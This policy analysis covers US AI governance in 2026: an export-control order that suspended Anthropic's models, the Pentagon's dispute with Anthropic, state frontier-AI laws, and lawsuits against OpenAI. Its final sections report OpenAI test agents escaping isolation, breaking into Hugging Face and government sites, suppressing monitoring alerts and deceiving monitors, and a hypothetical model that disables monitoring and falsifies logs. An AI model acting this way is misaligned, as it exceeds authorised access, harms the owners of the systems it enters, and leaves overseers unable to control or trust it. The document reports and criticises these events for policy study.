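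Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, a section of the act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for seeing that risk, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for foreigners of every nationality.

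The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, under the "deemed export" rule. If an engineering firm in California shows controlled technical drawings to an Indian employee in its office, the regulations treat the disclosure as an export to India, even though the drawings never leave California. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents. Lutnick applied it to AI models, so Anthropic had to cut off a French student in Boston as well as a customer in Paris.

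Anthropic could not do that selectively. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed the student in Boston, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Since the order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, the company shut the models down for everyone.

The order therefore had a much wider effect than its terms required. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, including any criminals who wanted to misuse Fable 5. A developer that builds such a check could limit the effect of a future order of this kind to foreign customers and staff. Rozenshtein points out, however, that those staff may include the researchers a company needs to fix the problem.

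### Whether using a model is an export

Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports. The dispute is over whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad types a question and receives an answer from a computer in the United States.

The government has a reasonable starting point. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless observes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software as well as physical goods. A frontier model has both civilian and military uses, like much of what the controls are meant to cover. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, also found the legal framework plausible on its face, and he considers a model's weights the clearest case of controlled technology. But customers who use a model over the internet never receive the weights, so a control on weights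 alone would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them.

For its order to cover customers, the department has to show that answering a prompt "releases" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a stretch, because a user sees the answer but not the weights, design or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. It had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on those opinions, which were still on BIS's website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

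The department could reply that access to a model allows rivals to copy it. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes, with much work, reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed export rule still covers only the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model a controlled release.

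Rozenshtein offers the government another argument. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers, such as working instructions for a cyberattack, might fit that definition. This argument avoids the problem of release because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than particular kinds of answer, and it did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone build. Based on the published arguments, the department's case is fairly strong for foreign employees who handle the weights but weak for ordinary customers.

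No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who complained that an agency could cut off a commercial service "without warning, without evidence, and without process". An order that lasts eighteen days can easily end before a judge rules on it, and the department can still make the same legal claim again.

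On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to restore access. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the act prescribes for identifying an emerging technology.

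Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. He said that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy departments on licence applications but does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter. This covers the rules for the letters, but the House members had asked about the emerging-technology section that Lutnick also cited. Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risk. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought highly of the safeguards.

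### The supply chain label and the request to OpenAI

By June the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of its model Claude. The Defense Department wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those too. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

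Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with it. The department formally applied the label in early March. These measures threatened Anthropic's business with the government's many suppliers, though the public could still use Claude.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process (US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). She noted that Hegseth had been prepared to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he treated it as a threat. On 25 September,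 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the military considered authorised (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News (2026), *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

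On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Samuel Morse expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The litigation shows that judges will examine a national security decision about an AI company, but slowly, as the first full ruling came almost six months after the label. In April, the Washington court had refused to suspend the label while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

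This history makes it harder to accept the June order as a purely technical decision. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. In *Check Before Launch*, the centrist think tank Third Way notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had abilities similar to Fable 5's but drew a very different response. It asks whether officials would have issued the same order after a similar call about OpenAI. None of this proves retaliation. If Sacks's account is accurate, another explanation is that Anthropic had turned down a request to act voluntarily.

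Soon afterwards, officials also restricted Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, but by request rather than by order. Two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit its release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities and said that OpenAI had been working with officials since before Anthropic's shutdown. Lutnick also spoke to Altman because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

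The request weakens the theory that the administration only wanted to hurt Anthropic. But Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later used the June order as a warning to other developers. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's executive order.

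### A power to stop models, without a procedure

The June order shows that a government can stop a frontier model without an AI law. One cabinet secretary did it with a letter on a Friday evening, and the company obeyed while publicly disagreeing with him. If a model were about to help criminals shut down hospitals, the ability to act within hours would be very valuable.

But the government had less control than the speed suggests. That control depended on Anthropic choosing to comply with a legal claim that no court had tested, and a developer willing to risk the penalties would have had serious arguments against that claim. The order also left similar models available. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone could get the abilities in Amazon's report from GPT-5.5 or from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model.

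The US government was able to withdraw the models, but it also needs to be able to identify dangers without relying on competitors and investors. Officials had examined Fable 5 before its release, then acted three days after the release on information from another company. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the order came before the classified testing process in Trump's executive order could have started.

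Rasser argues that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging a frontier model's security risks and no proportionate remedies for the risks it finds, so he would not call this oversight. He writes that even if officials' technical case was sound, good evidence calls for a structured process, and in June the government had to believe one technology company over another. His argument does not depend on the claim that officials wanted revenge.

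The outcome of the dispute supports his point about remedies. A better filter fixed the reported problem, and Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build it and get the models approved. An authority with the power to order a repair could have set a deadline for that filter and checked the result. If Sacks was right about the danger, leaving Fable 5 online during the work would have been reckless, so any sensible procedure would still need an emergency stop. But the procedure could require the agency using it to give written reasons, review the decision by a fixed date and state what the developer must do to get the model back online. Lutnick did not have to do any of this in public. Secrecy about the flaw was defensible, since details could have helped attackers, but the four House members had offered to hear the evidence in a classified session.

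On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company in its position would naturally want more procedure, which gives it time and grounds to object. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a government power to block dangerous models days before the letter arrived.

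Rasser proposes a permanent review agency. The usual objection is regulatory capture, meaning that over time the agency would come to serve the companies it supervises, or whichever party held the White House. Rasser thinks the events of June support creating the agency. With no institution to check what companies told officials, he argues, "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes", which is itself capture. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of another company's product, and outsiders still do not know whether anyone independent had confirmed the report first.

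The Cato Institute (2026) makes the best reply. It agrees that the existing process is obscure, complaining that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. But it expects an agency with power over releases to suffer from capture and political interference too. A permanent agency would also rule on many more models than an emergency order covers, so companies and politicians would have more decisions to influence. A formal finding that a rival's model was unsafe might be harder to challenge than a hurried letter, because it would look like neutral expertise.

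Cato's warning is a good reason to limit any new agency's powers and allow appeals against its decisions. It is a weaker reason to leave the law unchanged, because BIS can keep sending "is informed" letters whether or not Congress creates an agency. A president can improve the procedure by executive action, but the next president can undo the change, as the Atlantic Council warns in *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. People who fear political control of AI releases would therefore need Congress to narrow the export power, or at least to require reasons, deadlines and prompt court review whenever it is used.

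## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on frontier AI, but Congress has not. The state laws require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and they impose fines on large developers that refuse. They do not let a state delay or withdraw a model because it is dangerous, so none of the three states could have issued the Commerce Department's June order.

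### From a vetoed bill to three statutes

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Written by state senator Scott Wiener, it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and exposed them to liability for catastrophic harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of the state's members of Congress intervened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. One point of dispute was its fixed computing threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, critics feared that the threshold would eventually cover routine work while missing smaller models that reached dangerous abilities more efficiently.

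Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on disclosure instead, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom as saying that California had a role in shaping AI policy beyond its borders, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". He also said the law "does a little, not enough".

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act the same year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final text dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines.

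Illinois included audits and whistleblower protection in its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers amended the bill in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit and that private citizens could not sue under the act, and moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

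### What the three laws require

All three laws use the same two thresholds. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York's final RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) use both numbers.

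Most of the duties fall on large developers. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. When it releases a model, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

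The three laws differ mainly in deadlines, protections and checks.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
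| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Whistleblower protection in the law | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | None | Same group as in California |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | At least every two years, with a share of the office's costs | At least every year, with a share of the agency's costs |
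| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A large developer's framework is legally binding in all three states, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks it, but the company decides what to promise. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Companies therefore have some reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break. If a company weakens its framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so customers and journalists can at least see what changed.

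In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the centre-right think tank AEI, John Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But someone still has to check compliance with flexible rules, and the states differ considerably on this.

In New York and Illinois, large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Registration is weaker than licensing because neither statute provides for refusing a developer whose model is unsafe. The developer supplies only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The fees may matter more than the filings because they pay for staff. New York's office can also write new rules, including further reporting duties, without new legislation.

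The Illinois audit goes further than the White House accord, which left the auditor's independence undefined. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state.

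The auditor checks whether the company met the law's disclosure duties and followed its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe. The developer redacts the audit report, within limits, and the act entitles the state only to the redacted version, so Illinois officials might know less about a company's failings than the auditor the company hired.

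Whistleblower protection partly makes up for the lack of inspections. California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing covered employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents are covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced this limit to late amendments. In California, an engineer on an unrelated product who found evidence of danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

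### One incident, three deadlines

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. Neither stage crosses the threshold alone, but together they come to 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the model is a frontier model. The company earned $2 billion in 2027, which makes it a large developer, and it offers the model in all three states.

In March 2028 the model is writing software inside the company when it disables a monitoring program and falsifies the logs to hide this. No one has set it a test of deception, and nobody is hurt. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March, engineers establish what happened and conclude that it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This counts as a critical safety incident in every state, and the company owes

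- a report to New York's office by 9 a.m. on Thursday 9 March;
- a report to the Illinois emergency agency and Attorney General by the same hour;
- a report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 21 March.

If the model had also tampered with a hospital's drug records and put patients in immediate danger, the company would have had to alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it has not finished investigating.

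A company with $2 billion in revenue that failed to report an incident to any of the three states could face a first penalty of up to $1 million in each. The maximum total of $3 million would be 0.15% of its revenue. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have to file the same incident reports, but the penalty clauses for failing to file them name only large developers.

### The first year of SB 53

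SB 53 is the only one of the three laws whose main duties have been in force long enough to judge. Large developers had to change relatively little, because the leading ones already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, but said that some companies' reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. For the leading companies, the main change was that they can now be fined for not following their frameworks.

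*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long Carnegie Endowment study published in November, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. The study calls the law "a critical first step", but says that California must build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It adds that the state still has to decide some basic questions, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency.

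SB 53 provides only weak means of checking companies' compliance. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but the law gives it no power to test a model, enter a company's premises or order an audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group favours stricter federal rules, but the text of the law supports its reading.

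Expertise is another constraint. The office usually responds to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Unlike its counterparts in New York and Illinois, it cannot charge developers under the frontier law to pay for AI specialists. One member of the Carnegie study's writing group has joined the office, but another joined Anthropic and one of the study's advisers joined OpenAI, so the state has to recruit from the same small group of people as the companies it oversees.

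SB 53's most public test was the Hugging Face break-in in July. Pho reports that, according to the state, the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone is hurt. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its own developer also counts, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

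A high threshold spares officials many trivial reports, but it also excludes most near misses, which could warn them of a danger before anyone dies. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their faster deadlines would not have helped with an incident that fell outside it. New York's office could try to fill the gap through its rule-making power, while California and Illinois would probably need new legislation. California later sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for the break-in, but a lawsuit after the fact does not give officials early notice.

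The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state does not have to produce its first annual summary until 2027. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated, so it may show how many incidents California reviewed but not which companies had them.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress could replace these state laws with a federal statute, but some Republicans have tried to stop state regulation first. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

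In December 2025, Trump tried to block state AI laws without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365. The order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order could not cancel those laws itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that this would take further action by a federal agency or a court, and advises companies to treat the California and New York requirements as fully operative.

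The federal government could argue in court that a state law conflicts with federal policy or obstructs trade between states. The first argument is hard to make while Congress has passed no frontier AI law, because a president's policy preference does not normally displace a state statute. The second is stronger, since a few states are setting duties for companies that sell nationwide. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which MultiState thinks may help the law survive a challenge.

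So far the threat has not stopped the states. Six months after Trump's warning, they were increasingly regulating AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois followed a few weeks later. In August, KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) still described a challenge under the order as a possibility. Addicting Info's October explainer, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, treated a court fight over Colorado's AI law, rather than over any of the three frontier statutes, as the test case.

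Congress may again try to block state AI laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced, would suspend state laws on model development for three years while creating a federal framework.

### Whether the patchwork is costly

Businesses usually object that each of the fifty states could write its own rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, calls the state laws "an emerging patchwork". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) objects to "another unique state standard". Even small differences between state laws cost money, because a company has to identify them, comply with each law and watch for changes. Lawyers' fees also take a larger share of a small developer's income, although the $500 million threshold exempts small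 companies from most of these duties.

The three laws differ only slightly. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and release reports in California and New York identical. This is nearly right, but New York requires a description "in detail" and California does not. A developer can write one framework for all three states, and meeting the 72-hour deadline also meets California's. That leaves two registrations, the fees and the Illinois audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework".

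Federal standards could also satisfy some of the states' requirements. A developer in California or New York can meet the incident-reporting duty by following federal rules or guidance that the state has accepted as equally strict. A developer that chooses this route breaks state law if it then fails to comply, so federal guidance with no penalties of its own could become enforceable. Illinois would let federal rules replace more of its act, but only if they also required independent audits.

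Overriding the state laws without a federal replacement would therefore save developers little and leave them free to stop publishing or reporting. By contrast, a federal law with duties at least as strong would spare companies the duplicate filings and could draw on classified information and expert testers that no state has. It would also answer the fair complaint that voters in Texas have no say over the California legislators who in practice set national rules.

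The patchwork objection is more persuasive about future state laws than about current ones. On 18 November Newsom proposed giving California the power to shut down AI in an emergency, baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Legislators introduced a set of AI bills in December. If California gains a shutdown power and the other states do not, developers will no longer be able to comply everywhere by following the strictest deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so an order from California's governor could affect users in every state.

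## The Hugging Face break-in and who could respond

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is a program that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out a task with little human direction. No federal or state law gave officials a right to supervise the internal experiment that led to the break-in.

### What the agents did

On 8 July, OpenAI began a large round of tests of its models' hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives the best account of the scale in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face.

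Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The administration had just approved GPT-5.6 for release, but officials have published nothing to suggest that they also looked at how OpenAI supervised its own experiments.

The damage was small for an attack of this size. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, data or applications (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). In late July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also entered four other online services (Abdullahi, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*, 2026).

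OpenAI's agents had also got into government systems. On 18 June, almost three weeks before the July tests began, one entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe, at that stage, that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

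In late September OpenAI disclosed that agents had also targeted American government websites. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) lists sites run by the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The agents accessed Census and SEC data and tried to hack the Education site (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The Census Bureau, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department.

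Victims can struggle to tell whose agent targeted them. The research lab Transluce found crude hacking attempts against a US Education Department site on 17 June and, separately, against Library and Archives Canada. Officials in both countries found no sign of a compromise. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled activity that others had traced to the company. Unless developers are required to report such incidents, a government may never learn which company to question.

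### Who found out, and from whom

The break-in was public before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that the agents responsible were its own. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, dates from 20 July. On 23 July the White House was "monitoring" the incident, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026).

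Six weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline over a bypass that had caused no known harm. By early December, no federal agency had announced a fine, prosecution or binding order against OpenAI over its agents' intrusion. The administration's later steps, the September accord and the Super Intelligence Force's instruction to report incidents, applied to developers in general and carried no penalties.

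Some of this difference comes from the law. Congress has not required developers to report incidents or to contain models safely during tests. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access computers without permission, and nobody has produced public evidence that OpenAI's staff told the agents to attack. The Federal Trade Commission could still act if OpenAI had misled the public about its safety practices. On 25 September, a hundred days after the June attempt on its website, the Education Department learned of it from Transluce.

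No federal body published an investigation, so the public has relied on one that OpenAI agreed to. Two METR employees and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and its plans for repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

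METR wrote that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had affected some drafting and editing decisions. It stands by its findings, and there is no sign that it hid anything serious. But an investigator with a statutory right of entry would not need to worry about being invited back. METR now wants independent researchers to look for the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, this would require deep access and could take weeks or months.

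State attorneys general had more power to demand answers. In August, Pennsylvania's joined a coalition of states pressing OpenAI for information (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. That agreement had more legal force than anything in the White House accord, but it did not prevent the break-in.

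According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. The company had voluntarily disclosed only 27 to the public.

Australia's government could do much less, even though one of its own systems had been breached. Prime Minister Albanese could only describe the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complain to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure. OpenAI had informed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the Australian government was also responsible for some of the delay. Hollingworth (2026),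 in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, adds that three other government systems may have been affected.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, chose the incident as the subject of its first brief, which it released on 21 September. The panel can assess evidence but cannot punish a company. According to the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel worries more that the way developers now train agents can give the agents aims nobody intended, and that they may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it.

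Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this treats a company's misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelines corporate liability, which has worked elsewhere. They are right that a developer remains responsible for the experiments it runs, however strangely its agents behave. But misalignment and corporate misconduct are compatible explanations, and OpenAI itself blamed a systemic failure of both alignment and security (Otto, 2026, in *OpenAI*). Courts have long judged whether companies took reasonable precautions, but if the cause lies in the training methods, a court can find the company at fault without knowing what repair to order.

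### OpenAI's own restraint

After the break-in, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. By 28 September it had also announced a pause in training its most capable models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only once it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place.

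OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

These decisions are good evidence that a developer will sometimes withhold a product it could sell. OpenAI gave up a product it had already paid to train, though no statute required it to. The internal tests also caught a problem that the federal process might have missed, because the threshold in Trump's June order depends on hacking ability rather than honesty or obedience.

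But the company made these choices under heavy outside pressure, with one state already suing it, another investigating and a prime minister complaining in public. It also decided for itself what improvement was sufficient, and it did not need any outside authority's approval to resume training. The pause also left some dangers unaddressed. In early October OpenAI reported that agents already working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay to its releases seems to have been short.

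### The suits in California and Florida

Florida had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, before the break-in. On 28 September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, cited the new incidents in asking for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. California's suit followed on 16 November and centres on the break-in.

| | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court | Highlands County circuit court |
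| Defendants | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman |
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act; negligence; strict liability; fraudulent misrepresentation; public nuisance |
| Main orders sought | End the unlawful practices and the nuisance | Until trial, no new models without independent safety guardrails, and no minors in Florida on ChatGPT |
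| Money sought | $2,500 per violation by each defendant, restitution and profits | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages and profits |
| Position in early December | Pending | No reported ruling on the injunction |

California had concluded that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and its case rests on general laws instead. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI broke it by promising safety while developing models that ignore instructions, cheat and deceive their monitors. He also argues that the risk OpenAI's agents pose to infrastructure and the public is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. A court can order whoever is responsible for a public nuisance to end it.

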